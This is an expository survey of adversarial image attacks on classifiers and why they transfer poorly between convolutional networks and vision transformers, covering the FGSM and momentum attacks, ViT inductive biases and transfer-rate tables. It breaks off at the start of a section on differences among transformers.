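# Inductive biases of vision transformers and the transfer of adversarial attacks between models

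## Adversarial images and how they pass from one model to another

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The attacker computes the alteration from one classifier, but the altered picture sometimes fools others too, including ones the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer. A picture built against a convolutional network (CNN), which slides the same small filters over the whole image, tends to fool other CNNs more often than it fools a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The two families are built on different assumptions about images. A common explanation for failed transfer is that the alteration is fitted to peculiarities of the model it was computed from.

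An image classifier is a function from pixel values to labels. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A neural network converts these numbers into one score per class, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Most research on transfer uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, so the network outputs 1,000 probabilities and predicts the class with the highest. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on labelled examples. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, the usual loss is $J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is near zero when the network gives the true label a probability close to one and grows as that probability falls.

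In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept the network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every sample they tried. They altered a set of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet CNN, labelled them all "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left the classifier right about half the time, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

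In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a network. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input shifts by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

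### Known models and unseen models

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network, including its weights, and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such copy. Some black-box attacks send the model many queries and work from its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and submits the finished image to the unseen target without querying it first. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this setting by assuming that the attacker knows the inputs are pixels but doesn't know the target's training data or classifier type.

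To compare attacks, researchers must limit how much an attack may alter an image. This limit, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale and then kept to 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they notice them at all. Most later work uses 16 or 8.

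The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial images that a model misclassifies. An image that the target model already misclassified before the attack also counts as a success. To avoid this, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) used only images that all seven of its models classified correctly before the attack.

### The iterative sign attack and its momentum version

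Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear argument into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM): compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its signs, and move every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the move in small steps. Their version, now generally known as I-FGSM, starts from the clean picture, $x_0 = x$, and updates it by

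$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \,\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}$ pulls any value that has strayed back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and within the range 0 to 255.

In each step, the surrogate computes probabilities for the current picture, and the attacker uses them to calculate the loss for the true label. Backpropagation, which also supplies gradients during training, then gives one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values. The number is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if lowering it would. The attacker keeps only the signs of these numbers. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, $\alpha$ is 1.6, so each value goes up or down by 1.6 per step. A value that starts at 120 ends at 136, the most the budget allows, if it receives a positive sign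 in all ten steps, and returns to 120 if its sign alternates.

Dong and colleagues added a memory of earlier steps. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \,\}$$

The fraction rescales each gradient so that its absolute values sum to one, which stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step. At $\mu = 0$ the attack reduces to I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ the total is the sum of all the rescaled gradients so far. Suppose the rescaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are +3, +2 and −1, in some small unit. On the third step, I-FGSM moves the value down, while MI-FGSM with $\mu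 = 1$ moves it up again because its total is +4. When Dong and colleagues varied $\mu$ between 0 and 2, success against unseen models peaked at around 1.

Much of the field still uses the test setting from their experiment: 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 16 and ten steps, with $\mu = 1$ for the momentum version. The usual surrogate today is a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. This shared setting makes results easy to compare, but it may overestimate how well an attack transfers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that high transfer rates can come from the choice of surrogate when the surrogate is a single ResNet-50 that has had no training against attacks.

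### Overfitting to the surrogate

Dong and colleagues computed attacks on Inception v3, a CNN, and tested the resulting images on three other CNNs. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
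| MI-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Increasing the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten makes the attack succeed every time on the surrogate but less often on every other model. Dong and colleagues found that its success against unseen networks fell gradually as they added steps, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high.

Dong and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial image to training a model, and transfer to generalisation, meaning performance on data not used in training. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) matched the surrogate to the training set, the adversarial image to the trained weights, and the unseen targets to the test set. The optimiser in an attack adjusts the pixels while the surrogate stays fixed, just as in ordinary training it adjusts the weights while the data stay fixed.

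Given this comparison, methods that help models generalise, such as momentum and more data, are worth trying on attacks. Each surrogate model acts as a training example for the attack, and using several helps a good deal. I-FGSM images that Dong and colleagues built on Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 or ResNet-152 alone fooled Inception v3 in 35.8%, 37.8% and 26.7% of cases respectively. Images built on all three together fooled it in 72.1%. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) defines a "transferability error" similar in form to generalisation error, and takes the similarity as a sign that the analogy may be valid, though this does not prove it.

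Overfitting has more than one meaning in this literature. *Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance* (2021) uses the word for the gap between success on the surrogate and success on other models. That definition is too loose here, because any two models that differ will show some gap. Even FGSM, which takes a single step and can hardly have over-optimised anything, shows a gap of more than 40 points in the table. In the stricter sense, adversarial overfitting occurs when more optimisation on the surrogate raises success there but not on targets, as in the I-FGSM row.

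Still, some of what looks like overfitting in this row could come from a smaller total change to the picture. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16, while I-FGSM leaves many values short of the limit because the signs of their updates flip along the way. Dong and colleagues raised this possibility for their own method. They measured steadier update directions under momentum, and noted that steadier directions also make the overall perturbation larger, which may itself help transfer.

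Overfitting cannot fully explain adversarial images, because if it did, none would transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained several small networks on handwritten digits and tested each network's adversarial images on the others. Images built on one two-layer network caused 20.3% errors on a smaller network of the same type, while stronger random noise caused none. They concluded that adversarial images are "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model". An adversarial image seems to contain some changes that work on many models and some that work only on the surrogate. The second kind comes from the part of the surrogate's gradient that reflects the surrogate's own peculiarities. Later sections call this part the surrogate-specific gradient.

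The analogy with training does not explain what those peculiarities are. Demontis and colleagues describe a complex surrogate as having a bumpy loss, where an attack can stop at a local peak that is absent even from the same type of classifier trained on different data. Dong and colleagues describe "exceptional decision regions" around a picture, where one model's answer changes and other models' answers do not. These are regions in the space of all possible pictures rather than parts of one picture, such as a dog's ear, so evidence for them does not by itself show that an attack has concentrated on the wrong part of the image.

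### From one family of models to another

The networks in the table are all CNNs. The success rate drops more steeply when an attack passes to a different family of model. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues found that I-FGSM attacks made on a ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images and a ViT on 7.5%.

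*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) attributes such a drop to architecture. Most attacks search for adversarial images among pixels, but this one searches the internal space of an image generator. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it reaches a 71.3% success rate on a ViT, 21.8 points above the best competing method. The paper's explanation is that many competitors "overfit architecture-specific inductive biases". That may be right, but the higher success rate does not show whether the improvement comes from the different search space or from the overfitting the attack might avoid.

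Any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules that disagree about new cases, so a learning method needs some further basis for preferring one rule. This basis is its inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). For example, a method that fits a straight line to scattered points rules out, before it has any data, countless curves that pass as close to the points. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, locate such biases in a network's architecture, in penalties added to its loss, and in training choices such as data augmentation and the optimiser. The part that comes from the architecture is the architectural prior, and it differs between ViTs and CNNs.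 *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the ViT, says the model has "much less image-specific inductive bias than CNNs".

There are two separate questions about transfer. The first is whether attacks that exploit biases shared by many models transfer better than attacks that do not. The second is whether attacks fail to transfer because they are fitted to model-specific regions, which are areas of the image that influence the surrogate's decision but not the decisions of other models. Answering yes to one does not settle the other, because an attack might transfer well by exploiting a shared bias while ordinary attacks fail for reasons unrelated to where in the image they act.

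## The assumptions built into vision transformers, and which of them other models share

An attack's gradient passes backwards through every layer of the surrogate, so the assumptions about images built into those layers can affect the perturbation. Whether another model responds to the resulting patterns depends partly on whether it shares those assumptions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Most parts of the vision transformer therefore have no image-specific assumptions built in, and the few that do are early in the network.

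### A vision transformer, step by step

ViT-Base, a common vision transformer with 12 layers and 86 million weights, first cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the model flattens each patch, with three colour values per pixel, into a list of 768 numbers. This step assumes locality, the idea that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, point out that pixels inside one patch go through all later computation together, while two adjacent pixels on either side of a patch border can affect each other only through self-attention.

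Next, a learned matrix $E$ turns each of the 196 patches into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. Using the same matrix for every patch is weight sharing, and it assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. CNNs make the same assumption by sharing their filters. Even a "pure" vision transformer starts with one convolutional layer, because cutting out the patches and embedding them is together a convolution whose 16 × 16 filters move 16 pixels at a time, as Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) note in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*.

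The model then puts an extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens and adds a position embedding to each of the 197 vectors:

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Without $E_{\text{pos}}$, the later layers would have no information about where a patch came from. The position embeddings start out random, so the only assumption built into the architecture is that position may matter. The model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours, and even that they form a square grid.

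Twelve layers of the same design follow, and each begins with self-attention. With the tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix $z$, three learned matrices give every token a query, a key and a value:

$$Q = zW_Q, \qquad K = zW_K, \qquad V = zW_V$$

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = AV$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of a query, 64 in ViT-Base. Row $i$ of $QK^{\top}$ contains scores for how well token $i$'s query matches each token's key. The softmax converts the row into positive weights that sum to one, and the new token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer of ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results with another learned matrix.

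A convolution applies the same fixed weights to small neighbourhoods of every image. Self-attention computes its weights from the content of each image, and any patch can influence any other from the first layer, so it assumes very little about which parts of an image belong together.

The second half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes every token separately with the same weights. Like the patch embedding, it assumes that the same processing suits every location. Both halves add their input back to their output (a residual connection), so a full layer computes

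$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where MSA is the multi-head version of self-attention and LN rescales each token.

The classifier uses only the class token from the last layer, so all information about the image has to reach that one vector through attention. Many CNNs instead average their features over all locations before they classify. The class token is usable well before the last layer, but when Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) applied the classifier to it after every layer in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, accuracy was highest in the last few.

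### Shifts and permutations

Some of these assumptions have an exact mathematical form. Let $T$ be a change to the picture, such as moving everything one pixel to the right. A function $f$ is equivariant to $T$ if $f(Tx) = T f(x)$, which means that shifting the picture shifts the output in the same way. It is invariant if $f(Tx) = f(x)$, which means that the output stays the same. A convolution that moves one pixel at a time is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the picture's edge. A classifier's final output should be closer to invariant, since moving a dog across the picture doesn't change the correct label.

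Self-attention has a stronger symmetry, permutation equivariance. Let $\Pi$ be a matrix that reorders the tokens. The queries, keys and values reorder in the same way, and the softmax works on each row separately, so

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi QK^{\top}\Pi^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi V = \Pi A\,\Pi^{\top}\Pi V = \Pi A V$$

because $\Pi^{\top}\Pi$ is the identity. Reordering the tokens reorders the results and changes nothing else.

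A complete ViT has neither property exactly. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all 196 patches change. If it moves by 16 pixels, the patches keep their contents, but each lands in the next cell of the grid and receives a different position embedding. Permutation equivariance fails for the same reason, since two swapped patches receive each other's position embeddings. A ViT without position embeddings would classify a picture the same way whatever the order of its patches, but rearranging the pixels within a patch could still change the result.

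Ding and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same label to a picture and a slightly shifted copy. ViT-Small did so for 86.6% of pictures and ViT-Base for 85.6%. Random shifts of up to 15 pixels lowered ViT-Small's average accuracy only from 75.5% to 75.0%, so most of the label changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, or between right and wrong in roughly equal numbers. Ding and colleagues then made the patch grid follow the picture's content and replaced the position embeddings with a convolution that wraps around the edges. Consistency rose to 100%, and ViT-Small's accuracy rose to 76.4%.

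CNNs also fall short of exact equivariance, because some layers skip pixels and because images have borders. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) describes ordinary CNNs as surprisingly sensitive to small image transformations. More recent work on transformers studies shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The redesigned model in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) gives the same label after about 99% of such shifts when pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, but it needs more computation. The theory is less complete for standard ViTs. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists their equivariance to continuous shifts as a question still to study.

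### What training adds

Training can give a model properties that its architecture lacks. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the position embeddings of nearby patches became similar during training, as did those of patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others attended to a small neighbourhood, much as a convolution does. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models that ran a CNN before the transformer, which suggests that it serves the same function as early convolutional layers.

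Vision transformers need a lot of data to learn these regularities. A ViT with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used a similar amount of computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when both were trained on 90 million or more.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the contributions of architecture, data and augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). They measured the distance $d$ between the vectors that each model computes, just before classification, for a picture and for a transformed copy. Their score is $(b-d)/b$, where $b$ is the typical distance between the vectors for unrelated pictures. A score of one means complete invariance.

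Before training, the ViT was more invariant to translation than ResNet-18, a small CNN. This is possible because convolution makes features move with the object, which does not by itself keep the final vector constant. Bouchacourt and colleagues also tested for equivariance by checking whether a shift changed the vectors of different pictures in a similar direction. They found it in the untrained ResNet-18 but not in the untrained ViT.

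Training made both models more invariant to translation, and the ViT stayed slightly ahead. This second comparison is less controlled, because the trained ViT was a large model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, while the ResNet-18 had 70%. Another experiment in the paper supports its conclusion that invariance comes mainly from the data. Adding random translations to the training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 69.1%, a surprisingly large gain for a network that is supposed to handle translation already.

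Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured translation equivariance in intermediate layers. They shifted 2,000 ImageNet images by 1 to 32 pixels and correlated the resulting feature maps with shifted versions of the original maps. Four trained CNNs were more equivariant in their early and middle layers than a ViT and an MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention. This is compatible with the result on final vectors, since models can differ in their intermediate layers and still produce invariant outputs. The comparison included only one ViT, so it is weak evidence about ViTs in general. In separate tests on small images, random crops during training raised a CNN's equivariance and extra width lowered it, so being a CNN does not by itself determine how equivariant a network is.

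*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes one way a transformer can learn invariance. Self-attention can produce a reference location from a set of points, and the residual connection can then combine it with each point to give relative coordinates, which don't change when the whole set moves. A small model with the residual connection learned to do this, but one without it could not. The experiments used three-dimensional points, so they show that transformers can learn this mechanism, but not whether ViTs use it on photographs.

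### A transformer without locality

Nguyen and colleagues removed locality altogether by treating every pixel as a token and learning the position embeddings from scratch. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, a small transformer reached 86.4% accuracy with single pixels and 83.7% with 2 × 2 patches. On ImageNet at reduced resolution, a large transformer reached 76.9% with single pixels and 75.6% with 2 × 2 patches. A model can evidently classify pictures well without assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together.

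Vision transformers usually use 16 × 16 patches to limit computation. With one token per pixel, a 224 × 224 image would have 50,176 tokens, and the computation in self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed and shrank the image along with the patches, the model with single-pixel patches performed worst because it received so little information.

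They also tested the importance of locality by swapping pairs of pixels before dividing each picture into patches for an ordinary ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches. The same swaps were used for every picture in training and testing. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.5% with 10,000 swaps, and to 57.6% with 25,000, which moved nearly every pixel. Removing the position embeddings lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Naseer and colleagues similarly found that shuffling whole patches hurt transformers less than CNNs, and that a transformer without position embeddings still performed reasonably well.

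Nguyen and colleagues suspect that scrambling pixels does so much damage because it ruins weight sharing as well as locality. After the swaps, the single matrix $E$ is applied to a different mix of locations in each patch, so a pattern no longer looks the same from one patch to the next. The single-pixel model lacks locality but keeps its shared weights, and it performs well. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, weight sharing is the more important of the two assumptions that ViTs and CNNs have in common.

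### Broad structure and fine detail

Any picture is a sum of waves. Long waves (low frequencies) carry gradual changes such as shading and large shapes, while short waves (high frequencies) carry sharp edges and fine texture. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) filtered one or the other out of ImageNet test pictures. ViT-Base did better than a ResNet when the low frequencies were left and worse when the high ones were.

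*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a possible reason. It proves that the attention matrix $A$ is always a low-pass filter, meaning that it weakens high frequencies relative to low ones. Each output is an average with positive weights, which evens out differences between tokens, and stacking the attention matrices of several layers evens them out further. These frequencies describe variation from one token to the next, so the theorem doesn't cover detail inside a patch, which the token's 768 numbers can hold. A full layer also has an MLP and a residual connection that can preserve what attention alone would smooth away.

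*Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) makes it harder to maintain that each ViT layer mainly removes fine detail. It examined three ViT-based models, two versions of CLIP, which trains on pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which trains on pictures alone. At several depths, Kitessa and Zhao fitted a linear model that predicted, from the network's internal vectors, how a picture's energy was spread over twelve frequency bands. The average correlation between prediction and truth was 0.26 to 0.42 just after the patch embedding and 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle of the network. By the last layer it had fallen by 17 to 27%, about equally in all bands. If each layer mainly removed fine detail, the correlation should have fallen most in the high-frequency bands. However, a vector can record how much fine detail a picture has without preserving the detail, and Kitessa and Zhao tested no CNN,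 so the difference between ViTs and CNNs may still hold.

Training also affects these preferences. According to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), some augmentations produce an unusually strong reliance on high frequencies, and newer training recipes mostly improve performance on high frequencies while barely changing it on low ones. If a ViT and a CNN were trained differently, we therefore can't attribute the whole gap between them to architecture.

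In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that small filters with shared weights push a network towards high-frequency features, and that its adversarial perturbations then contain high frequencies too. They measured the frequency below which half of each perturbation's energy lies, and compared it across networks with small shared filters, networks whose shared filters span the whole picture, and networks with small filters that differ from place to place. This frequency was highest for small shared filters on datasets where fine detail is useful. Enlarging the filters lowered the share of energy in high frequencies. Small unshared filters behaved quite differently from small shared ones, so locality alone doesn't produce the effect.

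To test what such networks learn easily, Caro and colleagues hid a faint signal of the correct class in the high frequencies of small photographs, then trained linear networks on them. With three layers of small shared filters, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 98.5%. With small unshared filters it rose from 42.2% to 54.7%, and with full-size shared filters it barely changed, from 40.1% to 41.0%. All of the networks could use the same kind of signal when it was in the low frequencies.

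The mathematical explanation is that a filter confined to a small area must spread over many frequencies. Caro and colleagues prove the resulting link between smaller filters and higher-frequency perturbations only for linear networks, but the pattern also appears in full-size ImageNet models. CNNs had the highest-frequency perturbations, ViTs had lower ones, and mixtures of the two fell in between. ViTs with smaller patches had higher-frequency perturbations, which makes sense if the patch embedding acts as a convolution.

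A perturbation made on a CNN may therefore have much of its energy at frequencies to which a ViT is less sensitive. Caro and colleagues did not test transfer, so this is a hypothesis about why attacks fail to transfer between model families. Some attacks described later do manipulate frequency, though.

### Shapes, backgrounds and missing patches

The families also seem to differ in which parts of a picture they depend on, which is more relevant to the idea of model-specific regions. Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches in ImageNet pictures. DeiT-S, a small transformer, still classified 70% correctly, against 0.1% for a ResNet-50 of about the same size. The test favors the transformer because the black squares match its patch grid, so each token is either fully blacked out or unchanged, while a CNN's filters run across the artificial edges. Naseer and colleagues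 also found that ImageNet transformers decide by shape rather than texture more often than CNNs of similar size.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, pasted objects onto new backgrounds, some from the object's own class and some from a random class. The mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy less for transformers than for a CNN. To check whether augmentation explained this, they trained another copy of the CNN with the transformers' augmentation. This copy did better on the altered pictures overall, but its accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds grew. They therefore attribute the transformers' weaker dependence on background to architecture. The result makes it plausible that a CNN's decision rests partly on areas that matter less to a ViT, but it does not show whether attacks concentrate there.

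### Variants that restore convolutional assumptions

Researchers have since restored many of the inductive biases that the original ViT left out, and transfer experiments often use the resulting models as surrogates and targets.

DeiT changes the training rather than the architecture. It uses heavy augmentation, and one version adds a distillation token trained to match the predictions of a teacher network, typically a CNN. *Knowledge distillation to effectively attain both region-of-interest and global semantics* (2024) describes this as the teacher's inductive biases influencing the student. The distillation token ends up pointing in nearly the same direction as the class token. Naseer and colleagues measured a cosine similarity between the two of 0.96 in DeiT-Tiny and 0.94 in DeiT-Small.

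Swin restores locality inside the attention step. It computes attention only within small windows, moves the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merges tokens as it goes, so later layers work on a coarser grid, as in a CNN. It also adds a learned table $B$ to the attention scores, with entries that depend on how far apart two patches are:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}} + B\right)V$$

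None of this restores exact shift equivariance. When the picture moves, different tokens fall into each window, as Ding and colleagues point out.

PiT keeps attention over the whole image but adds pooling layers that reduce the number of tokens and lengthen each one, so it too progresses from fine to coarse like a CNN. Visformer uses convolutions in its early stage and attention later. In ConViT, some attention heads start out imitating convolutions, but training can loosen this constraint. *ConViT* (2021) calls this a "soft" inductive bias, meant to help when data are scarce without limiting the model when they are plentiful.

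These additions make the models behave more like CNNs. In the 2022 filtering experiment, ConViT, Swin and a similar model called Twins matched ViT-Base on low-frequency images and beat it on high-frequency ones. *Towards Flexible Inductive Bias via Progressive Reparameterization Scheduling* (2022) found that variants with more CNN-like frequency characteristics also resemble CNNs in how well they learn from small datasets. Swin is therefore closer to a ResNet in architecture than a plain ViT is, but this doesn't establish how much better attacks transfer from a ResNet to Swin, if at all.

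### Shared assumptions and shared data

Two models can also behave alike because they learned from the same images, rather than because their architectures share a prior. Most of the classifiers in transfer experiments trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with the same labels and often similar augmentation. If a texture predicts a class in those photographs, a CNN and a ViT may both come to rely on it, and one perturbation may fool both. In the experiments of Caro and colleagues, the frequency content of perturbations varied with the dataset as well as with the architecture. A perturbation that transfers from a CNN to a ViT is therefore weak evidence of a shared architectural assumption unless the two models trained on different data.

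The table covers only biases that come from the architecture, except for the one DeiT gets from its teacher during training. The boundaries between the two families are approximate because several variants borrow from both.

| Who makes the assumption | Assumption | Source in the model | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all image models | Neighbouring pixels belong together | Small filters in CNNs, patches in ViTs | The single-pixel transformer works without it |
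| Nearly all image models | A pattern means the same thing everywhere | Shared filters in CNNs; shared patch matrix and MLPs in ViTs | Position embeddings weaken it in ViTs |
| Nearly all image models | A fixed, coarse grid captures enough of the picture | Pooling and skipped pixels in CNNs, patch cutting in ViTs | Small shifts can change the label; some redesigned models avoid this |
| Transformers | Any patch may be relevant to any other | Self-attention over the whole picture | Swin restricts each attention step to a window |
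| Transformers | The picture's content should decide how patches combine | Attention weights computed from queries and keys | ConViT starts some heads as near-convolutions |
| Transformers | Averaging over patches is a useful way to combine them | Positive attention weights that sum to one | MLPs and residual connections can preserve differences |
| One variant: Swin | Nearby patches matter most, and their distance matters | Windows and the table $B$ | Moving the windows lets information spread |
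| One variant: PiT | Later layers need fewer, richer tokens | Pooling between stages | CNNs and Swin also work from fine to coarse |
| One variant: Visformer | Early processing should be local | Convolutions in the early stage | Later stages use attention |
| One variant: ConViT | Local processing is a good starting point | Heads that begin as near-convolutions | Training can remove the preference |
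| One variant: DeiT with a teacher | A CNN's answers are worth imitating | Distillation token and training loss | Comes from training; the rest of the architecture is a plain ViT |

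## How well attacks cross between transformers and convolutional networks

If attacks transfer because models share inductive biases, adversarial images should transfer more often between models with similar architectures. Researchers can test this by computing adversarial images on each model, showing them to the other models, and recording the attack success rate for every pair in a transfer matrix. Images made on a ViT should fool other plain ViTs most often, CNNs least often, and variants such as Swin at a rate in between.

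### Transfer within and between families

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT models are also CNNs but, like the ViTs, they train on a much larger dataset before they learn the final task. For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They attacked the surrogate with FGSM, a momentum attack and projected gradient descent (PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM), and kept the highest of the three success rates. The budget on ImageNet was about 16.

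The table below gives attack success rates in per cent, so a high number means the attack transferred well. The paper's table of white-box attacks instead gives the model's accuracy after the attack, so a high number there means the attack was less effective.

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
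| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-152 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

Most of the matrix fits the prediction. Adversarial images made on one of the two ViTs fooled the other about 90% of the time, and images made on one of the two ResNets fooled the other nearly as often. Between ViTs and ResNets, the rates ranged from 18.8% to 44.0%. Mahmood and colleagues also independently trained a second copy of each model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Images made on one copy of ViT-B/16 fooled the other 99.6% of the time.

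The BiT models are an exception to this pattern. Images made on one BiT model rarely fooled the other. Images made on BiT-50 fooled ResNet-50 24.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for images made on ViT-B/16, even though BiT-50 is also a 50-layer ResNet. Images made on either BiT model transferred poorly to every target in the table, so BiT models may be weak surrogates on ImageNet.

Input size also matters, and two models with nearly the same architecture can share as few adversarial images as a ViT and a CNN. Mahmood and colleagues tested another version of ViT-L/16 that takes images 512 pixels wide. Its adversarial images fooled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time, about as often as the 224-pixel version's images fooled ResNet-50. Resizing images to pass them between the two versions may damage the perturbation.

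The gap between families persists with newer attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that searches for points around which the surrogate's loss and gradient both change little. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled DenseNet-121, another CNN, on 95.1% of images and ViT-B/16 on 48.7%. The weakest competing attack fooled them on 65.8% and 17.2%. The new attack nearly tripled that success rate against the ViT but narrowed the gap between the two targets only from 49 to 46 points.

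### Differences among transformers

If architecture matters, attacks made on a ViT should transfer better to DeiT, which has the same basic architecture, than to Swin, which restricts attention to windows. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested seven surrogates against 18 targets on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven surrogates classified correctly. They reported what share of the adversarial images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target.

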